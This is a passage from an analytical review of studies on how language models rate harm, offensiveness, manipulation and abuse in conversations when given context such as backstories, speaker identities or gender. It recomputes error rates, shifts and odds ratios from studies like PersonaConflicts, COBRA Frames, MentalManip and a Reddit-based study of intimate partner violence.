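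The last column of the table shows why that verdict is doubtful. Let M be a model's average rating and H the average human rating, with a subscript for the kind of backstory. Then

(M_neg − H_neg) − (M_pos − H_pos) = (M_neg − M_pos) − (H_neg − H_pos)

The left side is the difference between the model's two errors. The right side is how much further the model's ratings moved between backstories than people's did. The difference is 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14 for Llama and 0.10 − (−0.04) = 0.14 for Gemini, so both models' ratings appear to have moved 0.14 points further than people's. If people's ratings moved by 0.18 points, the models' ratings moved by 0.32, nearly twice as far.

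That ratio is only a rough guide, because the human effect of d = 0.23 covers one chosen character's turns, while the error figures seem to cover both speakers'. A history that makes one person look worse can make the other look better, so the average human shift over all turns may be smaller than 0.18. If so, the models' overreaction was proportionally larger.

Averaged over the two kinds of backstory, Llama rated turns 0.18 points too harshly, and the negative backstories made its ratings harsher still. The general harshness could come from the many 4s in the worked examples. Those examples were in the prompt with both kinds of backstory, so if they raised every rating by a constant amount, that amount cancels out in the subtraction. Gemini had almost no general harshness (0.03 points), so nearly all of its average error came from overreaction.

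The calculation assumes that the errors come from the condition with the full context, which Shen and colleagues imply but don't state. The difference between the errors is positive for both models, which supports this assumption. If the models had rated the turns without a backstory, their ratings would have been the same for both sets of labels, so M_neg − M_pos would be zero. The difference between the errors would then be negative, because people rated turns more harshly after negative backstories. If the errors were an average over all three conditions, the backstory could have affected only a third of the ratings, and its effect on that third would have to be even larger than calculated.

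It also assumes that the two sets contain the same turns, but the believability filter may have removed some conversations from only one set. This would matter only if the models' errors in those conversations were unusually large or small.

The most serious uncertainty concerns the workers, because different people rated the two sets. If the 36 workers in the positive group happened to be stricter by temperament than the 55 in the negative group, the measured human shift was too small, and a model that reacted exactly as people do would appear to overreact. Suppose that workers' personal strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and that all of them rated equally many turns. The chance difference between two groups of this size then has a standard error of

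0.3 × √(1/55 + 1/36) = 0.064

and could easily reach 0.13 in either direction, about as much as the overreaction itself. Nor do the matching results for Llama and Gemini confirm each other, since both calculations use the same human ratings.

This uncertainty affects the claim that the models reacted more than people did, but not the claim that they reacted. As long as the workers' average ratings were at least as harsh in the negative set, Llama's and Gemini's own ratings must have moved by 0.14 points or more. GPT-4o's ratings must have moved too. If the backstories had not affected its ratings, its error would have fallen from −0.07 to about −0.25 in the negative set, because people's ratings rose. The test detected an error as small as −0.04 for Gemini, so it would almost certainly have detected one of −0.25. GPT-4o's ratings probably moved about as far as people's did, or slightly further.

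The explanation that Shen and colleagues propose may still be correct for some turns. A model could have an average error of +0.10 if it rated some cruel remarks too leniently and a larger number of harmless ones too harshly. Something like this may have happened with Gemini, which lost 8 points of F1 even though its average error was smaller than the one Llama had under positive backstories, where Llama's score didn't fall. Researchers would need to look at the errors turn by turn to find out.

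### Measuring the shift directly

F1 cannot reveal which way a model erred. Imagine a remark that people rate 2 after a positive backstory and 3 after a negative one, and three models that all agree with people in the positive case:

| Rater | After positive | After negative | Shift | Correct label after negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | +1 | |
| Model that ignores the backstory | 2 | 2 | 0 | no |
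| Model that moves the wrong way | 2 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Model that overreacts | 2 | 4 | +2 | no |

Each of these models missed a 3 and wrongly assigned another label. F1 doesn't depend on the order of the labels, so rating a 3 as a 4 counts as the same kind of mistake as rating it as a 1. But the failures would need different remedies, because the first model needs to give more weight to history and the last one needs to give it less.

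F1 can also fall a long way when ratings rise only slightly. Suppose people rate 80 of 100 turns as 1, 12 as 2, 6 as 3 and 2 as 4. A model gives the same ratings, except that it raises 19 of the 1s to 2 and all six of the 3s to 4. Its average error is only +0.25, the same as Llama's, but its F1 averaged over the four labels drops from 100 to 46. Most of the loss comes from the two rarest labels, because the model never assigns a 3 and three quarters of its 4s are wrong. A drop of 15 points could therefore come from exaggerated ratings even if the model understood the relationship well.

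A better measure would compare each turn with itself. For turn i, let

m_i = the model's rating after the negative backstory − its rating after the positive one

p_i = the same difference in the average human rating

The average of m_i − p_i is the excess shift, which the subtraction above estimates at 0.14 for Llama and Gemini. The average of m_i divided by the average of p_i is easier to interpret. This ratio is 0 if the backstory doesn't change the model's ratings on average, 1 if it shifts them as much as it shifts people's, above 1 if it shifts them more, and below 0 if it shifts them in the opposite direction.

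A model could have a ratio of exactly 1 and still change its ratings of the wrong turns. It might raise its rating of "See you at six" and leave its rating of a veiled threat unchanged. Researchers should therefore also report the correlation between m_i and p_i across turns, which is high only if the model changes its ratings on the same turns as people do. They should calculate all three figures for the chosen character's turns alone, so that opposite effects on the two speakers don't cancel out. To get accurate margins of error, they should resample whole conversations instead of single turns and account for differences between workers. With only two workers per version, p_i is very noisy for any single turn, which lowers the correlation. The averages are less affected because random errors tend to cancel, so adding more workers per turn would help the correlation most.

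Sauter and Schirmer use a measure of this kind for moral dilemmas. Their Contextual Preference Shift is the probability that a model chooses to break a moral rule in a changed version of a dilemma minus the probability that it does so in the original. One kind of change replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, for example when the hostages become "your family". To separate the effect of the change from that of the question's wording, they asked each question in three formats and two answer orders, ten times each. They also report a flip rate, the share of decisions that reverse, but it doesn't show the direction of the reversals.

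For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of any dilemma. People reacted most strongly when the victim was someone close, which raised their willingness to break the rule by 12 percentage points. Most models reacted more strongly to an explicit statement of the benefit of breaking the rule. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict whether a model changed its answers where people did. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the originals, but the correlation between its shifts and theirs was only 0.28 for changes in closeness. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched people on 35% of the originals but had correlations of 0.52 and 0.61 for the other two kinds of change.

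With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and 15 of the 18 correlations in the main comparison fall short of that. The comparison is good evidence that agreement with people and human-like shifts are separate things to measure, but weak evidence about which model has the more human-like shifts. It also concerns what someone should do, whereas PersonaConflicts concerns how harmful a remark is, so we can't use the size of the shifts in one to estimate their size in the other.

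Models don't always overreact. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared ratings of scenarios with ratings of reworded versions. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4's changed by 0.42 and those of three other models by 0.75 to 1.25. These are absolute differences, which ignore direction and count random variation as change, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.14 for Llama and Gemini. Still, given these results, it's risky to assume that any model given more context will exaggerate its importance.

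In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) took a survey experiment about the perceived accuracy of information, turned each person's situation into a prompt, and had models give a rating from 0 to 10. The models reproduced the direction of several of the human effects, but the size of the effects varied from model to model and did not consistently match the human size. Someone who wants to use a new model as a rater therefore has to check how much its ratings change on the task at hand.

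### What about newer models?

All three models are now out of date. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro on September 29, 2025, before Shen and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings that November. OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though it kept the model available to programmers at the time. Llama 4 Maverick is an open model that researchers can run on their own machines, so they can still investigate the largest drop in the study directly.

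Even the settings are becoming hard to reproduce. Google deprecated the temperature parameter for its models in July 2026, so researchers can't count on setting it to 0 for current Gemini models. Many current models also reason before they answer. Telling them not to output their reasoning may only hide it, so the old prompt may not test a new model in the same way.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the backstory experiment on models from 2026. The closest is another test by Lin and colleagues, who used PersonaConflicts to check whether models can distinguish conflicts from other conversations. GPT-4 wrote each conversation to be one or the other, so the correct answer comes from its instructions rather than from human raters.

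| Model | Correct answers | Answers in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Max | 90.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 52.7% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50.1% | 100% |

The two OLMo models, which Lin and colleagues ran on their own hardware and on a smaller sample, did hardly better than random guessing would if the two kinds of conversation were equally common. Some of the other models' mistakes were failures to answer in the required format. If the scores count all invalid answers as wrong, GPT-5.4 was right in 76% of its valid answers and DeepSeek in 87%, so formatting doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 came so far behind Qwen. Lin and colleagues think the results depend on the wording of the prompt and how a model interprets the labels. That seems plausible, because GPT-4 had instructions to make the peaceful conversations ambiguous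 and the conflicts extremely subtle. A model that calls an ambiguous exchange a conflict may simply have a lower threshold for conflict.

This test doesn't show whether newer models overreact to a backstory, because Lin and colleagues didn't compare a model's answers about the same conversation with a positive and a negative backstory. Even if they had, a single yes-or-no answer for a whole conversation would miss most changes in how harmful a turn seems.

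The experiment would not be difficult to repeat properly. Measuring a model's own shift requires no human ratings, so researchers could do it on all 5,772 conversations and use the 120 with human ratings to judge whether the shift is too large. They could run each model with and without the worked examples, and with and without reasoning. If the excess shift disappeared without the examples, the examples probably caused Llama and Gemini to overreact, and better ones might be enough to correct it.

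## Short descriptions of speaker and listener: offensive remarks, jokes and a friend's crime

Most raters don't have a paragraph of family history to go on. A workplace chat moderator may know only that a boss wrote a message and an employee received it. Even a description this short can reverse the meaning of a remark. "Wow! You're so articulate!!" is praise when a professor says it to a student, but a white person who says it to a Black colleague may imply that Black people usually aren't articulate.

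### Remarks with a situation, a speaker and a listener

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, used such examples in an early attempt to teach a model about context. Each of their frames combines a statement, a context and an explanation. The context describes the situation in two to eight words, such as "Debate about defunding police", and the speaker and listener in a few words each. The explanation has seven parts: what the speaker intends, which group the statement targets, how power differs between the people involved, what the statement implies, how the target feels, what the target may come to think or do, and whether and how the statement is offensive. Unlike a single rating of how problematic a statement is, a frame can therefore describe a speaker who means well and still does harm.

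Language models wrote almost everything in the collection. The statements come from Toxigen, a set of remarks that GPT-3 generated about demographic groups, and Zhou and colleagues used only those tagged "offensive". GPT-3.5 wrote likely contexts for each statement and an explanation for each context, which produced 32,582 frames. Three annotators checked samples. At least two found the context plausible in 92% of 500 cases and the explanation likely in 97% of 567 cases.

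The researchers then trained a smaller model, CHARM, to write explanations of the same kind. In a sample of 100 cases, all three annotators accepted 75% of the explanations from a version that had the context and 67% of those from a version that had never seen any context. The difference is fairly small, probably because many of the statements are crude generalizations about a group, which are offensive coming from almost anyone.

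Zhou and colleagues built a harder test from 1,000 remarks on a website that collects microaggressions, everyday slights that often sound like compliments or advice. GPT-3.5 wrote a harmless and an offensive context for nearly all of them. The researchers kept only the cases on which all three annotators agreed, which left 172 remarks with two contexts each. The table shows how well the models judged whether each remark was offensive in each context.

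| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM XL, without context | 50.0% | 72% | 72% |
| CHARM XL, with context | 66.5% | 99% | 66% |
| CHARM XXL, with context | 71.4% | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5, with context | 55.2% | 99% | 89% |

Zhou and colleagues don't report the false-positive rates, but half of the cases are harmless, so they follow from the other two columns:

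false-positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

Accuracy without context was bound to be 50%, because a model that sees only the words has to give the same answer for both contexts, and that answer is right for exactly one of them. The XL version that was given the context caught nearly all the offensive cases, compared with 72% for the XL version without it, but it still flagged 66% of the harmless ones. About four fifths of the gain in accuracy came from catching more offensive remarks, and the rest from flagging fewer harmless ones. CHARM had learned from remarks that were nearly all offensive to begin with, so it may have had too few examples of a context that makes a remark harmless.

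GPT-3.5 also had the context, but it flagged almost every remark. It interpreted the professor's praise of the student as implying that people of color are not usually articulate, although the context didn't mention people of color. Zhou and colleagues suspect that information in the prompt led it to overinterpret the remark. Most of the worked examples in that prompt were about prejudice, so this may be another case in which examples made a model more likely to interpret remarks as harmful.

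The contexts also differ in setting. Workplaces made up 27.5% of the more offensive contexts but 5.8% of the less offensive ones, while families made up 2.9% and 11.4% respectively. This fits earlier research in which people accepted ruder language from those they knew well. However, GPT-3.5 invented these settings after seeing examples that the researchers had written, so the percentages partly reflect which settings the model associates with prejudice. They also don't show that remarks within families are harmless, because the remarks come from a collection of slights against social groups, which differ from harms such as a parent's controlling behaviour.

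It is also hard to tell which part of the context reverses the meaning. In one pair of examples, a parent says "I'm sure it's just a phase" about a teenager's interest in video games or sexuality. The relationship is the same in both, and only the subject changes. In another pair, a man asks someone in a shop to get the owner. The request is normal if he is talking to an assistant, but if he is talking to the owner, a woman, he has assumed that she can't be the owner. To find the effect of the identities alone, researchers have to hold everything else constant.

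### The same joke from different speakers

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, told five models who was telling a joke to whom, such as a wealthy person to a poor person, and then swapped the two. The models had to pick one word for the style of the humor, such as "affiliative" or "aggressive", and one for the speaker's intent: "benign", "malicious" or "uncertain". Versions of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok each judged every combination three times, with the options in a different order each time.

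The measure of asymmetry gives a malicious verdict the value +1, an uncertain one 0 and a benign one −1. For speaker A and listener B, it is the average over all jokes of

V(A→B) − V(B→A)

where V is the value of the verdict. The result can range from −2 to +2, and it is positive if the models judge A more harshly as a speaker than B. If a model never answers "uncertain", the result is exactly twice the difference between the two shares of malicious verdicts. The published figures are close to this, as one would expect, since the models hardly ever chose "uncertain".

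The table shows averages over the five models. The jokes in the first four rows come from a set of 400 that mention no social group.

| Speaker and listener | Judged malicious | Judged malicious after the swap | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied to disabled | 46.2% | 21.4% | 0.50 |
| Wealthy to poor | 51.5% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| White to Black | 39.2% | 25.6% | 0.29 |
| Straight to gay | 32.5% | 19.8% | 0.26 |
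| White to Black, with jokes about another group | 73.1% | 44.3% | 0.60 |

These pairs are among the most extreme. Across all pairs, the average size of the asymmetry, ignoring direction, was 0.14 for jokes that mention no group, or about 7 percentage points.

The jokes in the last row put down a group that neither person belongs to, such as Chinese people. The asymmetry is about twice as large as for the neutral jokes. Making the speaker White and the listener Black instead of the reverse multiplies the odds of a malicious verdict by 1.9 for neutral jokes and by 3.4 for jokes about another group. This suggests that the asymmetry doesn't grow only because hostile jokes leave more room for disagreement about intent. For Claude and DeepSeek, however, the asymmetry between wealthy and poor speakers was smaller with jokes about another group than with neutral ones.

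Kim, Son and colleagues also tested whether a relationship between the speaker and the listener affects how the listener takes the joke. A model replied to the joke as the listener, and GPT-4o rated the reply from 1 (complete rejection) to 5 (fully positive). The averages below are for speakers and listeners who differ in sex, race or wealth. "Privileged" means male, White or rich.

| Relationship | Privileged speaker | Marginalized speaker | Difference |
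|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 3.30 | 3.72 | 0.42 |
| Friends | 3.62 | 4.04 | 0.42 |
| Boss to subordinate | 3.38 | 3.72 | 0.34 |
| Subordinate to boss | 2.86 | 3.20 | 0.34 |

These averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that friendship weakens the effect of privilege and workplace hierarchy strengthens it. Friendship made the imagined listener 0.32 points more tolerant whether the speaker was privileged or marginalized, and the difference between the two kinds of speaker stayed the same in each of the five models. The difference shrank among friends, from 1.26 to 1.12, only when the two people differed in ten traits at once. The models evidently used the relationship, but they mostly added its effect to that of the identities. In real life, knowing that two people are old friends should make their race or income a much weaker clue to what a joke between them means.

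### When is a difference between speakers fair?

Kim, Son and colleagues say that identical treatment would be a poor goal, because the same sentence can mean different things from different people. A fat person who jokes about fat people is laughing at themselves, unlike a thin person who tells the same joke. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to write jokes. GPT-4o refused to write jokes about fat people 45 percentage points less often when the request named a fat person as the speaker than when it named no speaker. Some of that difference is a correct use of context to work out what the speaker is doing. But half of the requests were for openly malicious jokes, and people can be cruel about their own group too.

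A difference in ratings is easiest to defend when someone can explain how the speaker's or listener's identity changes the meaning of the remark. "You're so articulate" implies a low expectation, which a well-known stereotype could have produced. A pun about breakfast means the same thing whoever tells or hears it. If a model calls the pun malicious more often when an able-bodied person tells it to a disabled person, the speaker is being blamed for belonging to a group rather than for anything in the pun.

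The study did not measure whether White people who joke with Black people mean harm more often than Black people who joke with White people, let alone whether this nearly doubles the odds for a harmless joke. If White speakers do mean harm more often, a rater who ignored group membership would make more mistakes, but most of the speakers whom the model judged more harshly would still have done nothing to deserve it. The case for considering group membership is stronger when rating harm than when rating intent. A listener who has heard many jokes at the expense of disabled people may be hurt by another, even if the speaker meant well, and a rater can take that into account without calling the speaker malicious.

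Jokes about a third group are harder to judge. Kim, Son and colleagues think that the identities of speaker and listener should not affect the verdict. A Black listener, though, might reasonably worry that a White person who mocks Chinese people also looks down on Black people. That would justify rating the listener's discomfort higher, but it wouldn't show that the speaker wanted to hurt the listener.

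The prompt may also have encouraged the models to rely on identity. If a description of two people mentions only their race, most readers will assume it is relevant, so human raters might show the same asymmetry. Kim, Son and colleagues report no human judgments of intent for these jokes, so their results show that the models treat speakers differently, but not that people would do so less.

One possible remedy is to put a rule about identity into the rating prompt. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) uses a prompt that gives the model a rater's demographic profile and asks whether that rater's group would find a post more or less offensive than people in general would. The prompt also tells the model to "Never infer an opinion from an identity" and to reason about norms and context instead. This rule is hard to follow when the profile contains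 little except identities, but it at least makes the model look for a reason in the post. A prompt about speakers could include a similar rule and advise the model to answer "uncertain" when the remark offers no such reason.

### A friend's crime and three questions about it

The experiments so far asked models for a verdict but did not test whether they could predict what people do in the same situation. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked for both in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*. Their study is about whether to report a crime, not how to rate speech, so its figures can't be applied to harmful messages. It is useful here because it separates a model's verdict from its prediction of what people do, which a rating prompt can easily mix up.

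Each scenario has a witness and a wrongdoer, who is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The offense is fraud, burglary or assault at one of four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranges from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000 with fabricated paperwork. Six models then answered yes or no to one of three questions and gave a reason:

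- Is it right to report it in that situation?
- Do people report it in that situation?
- Do you report it in that situation?

Each combination had several wordings, which made 432 prompts per question. For all three questions, reporting became more likely as severity increased and less likely as closeness increased, but the effects differed greatly in size between questions. Averaged over all scenarios, the models judged reporting to be right more than 90% of the time and answered that they would report more than 90% of the time. They predicted that people would report only about half the time.

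These averages limit how much closeness can have changed the answers. The four levels of closeness are equally common, so if the share of "yes" answers fell in even steps from 100% for strangers and averaged 90%, it would still be 80% for relatives. With an average of 50%, it could fall from 100% to zero. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* describes relationships as having a negligible influence on judgments of what is right, and the predictions as highly sensitive to both closeness and severity.

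In one scenario, the witness's best friend breaks into a home and steals the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. But when asked whether people actually report the friend, it answered no, because loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend may hold them back.

A model can predict that people will protect their friends and judge that they shouldn't without contradicting itself, although Kim, Kwon and colleagues call this an inconsistency. Similarly, a doctor can predict that many patients will stop taking their pills and still advise all of them to continue. It would be a problem if most people thought that loyalty to a friend sometimes makes silence right, and the models' verdicts left this out. To find out, researchers would have to ask people the same question about what is right.

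The study's comparison with people doesn't settle this. Four annotators judged 80 scenarios, and their answers ranked the scenarios in nearly the same order as the models' predictions of what people do. But the annotators apparently decided whether each case *should* be reported, so the study compared people's opinions about what is right with models' predictions of what people do. If so, people's sense of what is right may depend on closeness more than the models' does, which would make the models' verdicts look too rigid. With only four annotators, this remains a possibility, not a finding.

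The questions also have problems. A yes-or-no answer hides differences of degree, so a model that strongly favored reporting a stranger and barely favored reporting a brother would answer yes both times. And the question "Do you report it?" follows a story in which someone else witnesses a crime by *their* best friend. A model could answer as an outsider with no friendship to protect, and then closeness should make little difference. An earlier abstract on the project, *Mind the Gap*, lists another question, whether the model would *advise* the witness to report. That question is clearer and closer to what people ask chatbots.

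The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model. One predicted that people report 75% of the time and that it would do so itself 60% of the time, and it judged reporting to be right 58% of the time. Two others predicted that people report in fewer than 13% of cases, but that they themselves would do so in more than half.

Relationships do sometimes change models' verdicts. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, most models became more willing to break a moral rule when the person in need was a relative. Unlike people, though, they reacted less to this change on average than to the other two kinds. McManus, Mason and Young (2021) review evidence that people say they are more likely to help and protect family than others. A model can endorse that without excusing a crime, so helping a relative may also be an easier case than staying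 silent about a relative's crime.

Sauter and Schirmer also made a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Developers can therefore change how much a relationship affects a model's verdict, and this needn't match how well the model understands relationships.

People who rate conversations risk testing a model on how well it predicts a listener's feelings and then using it to judge harm, or the reverse. A model might correctly predict that a sarcastic remark from an old friend won't hurt, and still give it a 3 because the wording breaks a rule against insults. Predictions and ratings also differed when negative backstories improved Llama's predictions of how a listener would feel but made its ratings of harm too severe. Researchers can check for this problem by asking a model both questions about the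 same turn, in separate prompts, and changing only the description of the relationship. If the prediction changes and the rating doesn't, telling the model more about the relationship is unlikely to help, and the rating prompt would have to state how the relationship should count.

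## Accounts of manipulation and abuse, and the effect of swapping genders

A manipulative message can be polite, such as "I told your friends you were ill". *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang et al., 2024) defines mental manipulation as the use of language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". To apply this definition, a rater has to judge what the speaker wants, which is rarely clear from the words alone. For example, "You are too sensitive" can be an attempt to make someone doubt themselves, or a fair reply to a friend who has taken offense at nothing.

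### Manipulation in film dialogues

Wang and colleagues collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and replaced the characters' names with Person1 and Person2, so a rater knows the speakers only by what they say. Because manipulation is rare in most conversations, the researchers searched for likely cases in two ways. They looked for 175 typical phrases, such as "I know your manager", an example from Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* They also had GPT-4 Turbo label the whole corpus, checked 1,378 of the dialogues it had flagged, and found only 464 manipulative. They then trained a small classifier on these corrections and used it to pick the most likely cases from everything GPT-4 Turbo had flagged.

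Three students labeled each dialogue. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.60. All three gave the same answer for 2,915 dialogues, and most later tests use only these. About 69% of them are manipulative.

With instructions but no worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo missed 32% of the manipulative dialogues in the test set. It also flagged 312 (35%) of the 899 non-manipulative dialogues on which the students had agreed. Llama-2-13B, a smaller model from Meta, flagged 879 of the 899.

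Wang and colleagues conclude that models mistake rudeness for manipulation, after noticing that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to flag dialogues that contained profanity but no manipulative intent. This is plausible, but the number of false alarms doesn't show what caused them. Showing that would require comparing the false-positive rates for rude and polite dialogues.

Nearly three quarters of the candidate dialogues were chosen because GPT-4 Turbo had flagged them, so the non-manipulative dialogues include many that it had already flagged wrongly. Its false-positive rate for ordinary conversations is probably lower than 35%.

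### Better prompts and newer models

Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, had GPT-4 read a whole conversation and summarize what each person wanted. GPT-4 then judged whether the conversation was manipulative, using a second prompt that contained the conversation and both summaries. In a sample of about 876 dialogues, this method reduced missed cases from 187 to 130 but raised false alarms from 96 to 110. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.6%, compared with 70.3% for step-by-step reasoning without the summaries.

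Ma and colleagues designed the method because GPT-4 missed manipulation about twice as often as it raised a false alarm. But their sample contained about 605 manipulative dialogues and only 271 others. With the original prompt, GPT-4 missed 31% of the manipulative dialogues and flagged 35% of the others, so it was already slightly biased towards flagging. With the summaries, it missed 21% and wrongly flagged 41%.

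Two people checked the summaries for 50 dialogues and found that 82% correctly identified the manipulator. All 50 dialogues were manipulative, so this check couldn't show whether GPT-4 also attributes bad motives to innocent speakers, though the additional false alarms suggest that it sometimes does.

In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested newer models and trained small ones for the task. In *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025) also trained small models. The table compares results for dialogues that all three students had agreed on. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published scores, assuming a test set with 403 manipulative dialogues and 180 others.

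| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions only | 66% | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three worked examples | 72% | 79% | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72% | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 73% | 96% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 99% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 92% | 64% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained for the task | 79% | 90% | 47% |
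| Llama-3.2-3B, trained for the task | 83% | 89% | about 30% |

The three models from 2025 (GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5) are more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo mainly because they label more dialogues as manipulative, which raises accuracy when 69% of the dialogues are manipulative. If only 5% of conversations were manipulative and each model's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, about 8% of the flags from GPT-4 Turbo with instructions only would be correct, compared with 6% of GPT-5 Chat's. If a program flagged every conversation, 5% of its flags would be correct.

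GPT-5 Chat did no better on ReaMent, Gao and colleagues' collection of 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos. It got 70.9% of the test cases right, while answering "yes" every time would have got 70.3%. On courtroom dialogues it made the opposite mistake, missing 54% of the manipulative ones and flagging only about 5% of the others. It may have missed so many manipulative dialogues because it relied on a harsh or emotional tone as a clue, and courtroom speech is formal. It may also have treated pressure as normal when a lawyer questions a witness.

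Among other models, intent-aware prompting lowered the accuracy of all three small ones that Gao and colleagues tested before training, in one case from 62% to 46%.

Training helped more than prompting. Abdidizaji and colleagues had a reasoning model mark the manipulative lines in each dialogue. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B, first to find such lines and then to judge whether the whole dialogue was manipulative. Untrained Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters had stayed near 70% and flagged almost everything as manipulative. However, the trained model's training and test dialogues came from the same collection, so it may do worse on real conversations. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) criticizes film scripts as a source because they follow tropes, and uses conversations from reality shows instead.

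Another problem is that people can judge the same text differently, and a single reference label would hide their disagreement. For *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked teenagers, parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts to label 1,021 texts about attempts to influence young people. A language model had written the texts, and people had edited many of them. In one, a mother tells her son Kuba that nobody will take him seriously if he dresses in rags. A teenager thought she was belittling him and expected significant consequences, including low self-esteem. A communication expert also thought she was trying to make him afraid of how others would treat him, but rated the consequences as moderate.

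### The same post with four pairs of genders

*Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Levy, Adler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models treat men and women differently, which dialogues between Person1 and Person2 can't show. It used 29 short descriptions of disagreements between spouses, changed only the names, and made 13 models choose which spouse was right. All 13 sided with women most often and men least often. GPT-4o favored the first-named spouse 19 percentage points more often when the wife was named first than when the husband was. For the other models, this difference ranged from 11 to 63 points.

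In *Enhancing Detection of Relationship Abuse in Text with Multi-task Learning*, Rinks (2025) noticed a similar effect in small classifiers trained to detect abuse. In one test message, a boyfriend calls his partner's photo unflattering and says the partner looks desperate for likes. The classifiers gave the message a higher probability of abuse when the critic was a man rather than a woman.

Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, used longer accounts by real people. They selected 475 posts from r/relationship_advice, a large Reddit forum, in which the writer describes mistreatment by one other person and states both genders. A program changed the pronouns, names, family roles and gender tags to produce four versions of each post, and four models rated all 1,900 texts.

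The rating prompt described the model as an expert in abusive relationships and gave the genders of the author and the "perpetrator". The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to whether the post described intimate partner violence. It also answered questions about the types of unhealthy behavior and whether the perpetrator seemed to intend to exert power and control. The table shows how often each model reported violence.

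| Victim and perpetrator | GPT | Grok 3 | Gemini 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, mistreated by a man | 16.2% | 19.7% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| Man, mistreated by a woman | 12.2% | 16.4% | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| Woman, mistreated by a woman | 14.8% | 16.1% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Man, mistreated by a man | 17.1% | 19.9% | 35.5% | 36.3% |

The choice of model affects the results much more than the genders do. GPT and Grok reported violence in 12 to 20% of the posts, while Gemini and Llama reported it in about 31 to 40%. Part of the reason may be that the models apply the term "violence" differently. When both people were women, Llama found unhealthy emotional behavior in 41.8% of the posts and violence in 40.1%, while GPT found them in 26.8% and 14.8%. Llama apparently labels nearly all emotional mistreatment as violence, and GPT about half of it. The prompt doesn't define the term, and a definition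 would probably bring their ratings closer together.

Some of the posts may also be hard to judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which is not about abuse, found that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that language models disagreed about. Experts might also disagree about many of the posts in which only Gemini and Llama flagged violence. But a model with too low a threshold for flagging violence will disagree with the others even about easy posts, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that a post is ambiguous.

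GPT and Grok reported violence less often when the perpetrator was a woman, regardless of the victim's gender. Llama's rate was 40.1% with two women, 30.6% when a woman mistreated a man, and 31.1% when a man mistreated a woman. The last two rates are too close to be evidence that Llama treats male victims less seriously than female ones in mixed couples. Its answers about intent are better evidence of this, because it identified an intent to control in 31.9% of the posts when a man mistreated a woman and in 21.7% when a woman mistreated a man.

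### What the odds ratios mean

Prama and colleagues summarize the effect of gender with odds ratios. The odds of a "yes" are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. For male victims, GPT reported violence in 17.1% of the posts with a male perpetrator and 12.2% of those with a female one. The odds were therefore 0.206 and 0.139, which gives a female-to-male ratio of 0.68. The published ratio is 0.50 because the regression compares versions of the same post and includes a separate baseline for each post. A ratio of 0.50 doesn't mean that GPT reported violence half as often when the perpetrator was female.

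Across the four models, the published odds ratios for a female perpetrator range from 0.50 to 0.83, and all are statistically significant. However, the regression uses couples of two men as its reference group, so these ratios apply only to male victims. To get the ratio for female victims, one has to multiply by another coefficient, the interaction between the two genders. For GPT this gives

0.504 × 1.885 = 0.95

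The first row below contains the published ratios, and the other two follow from the published coefficients.

| Comparison | GPT | Grok 3 | Gemini 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male victim: female against male perpetrator | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Female victim: female against male perpetrator | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
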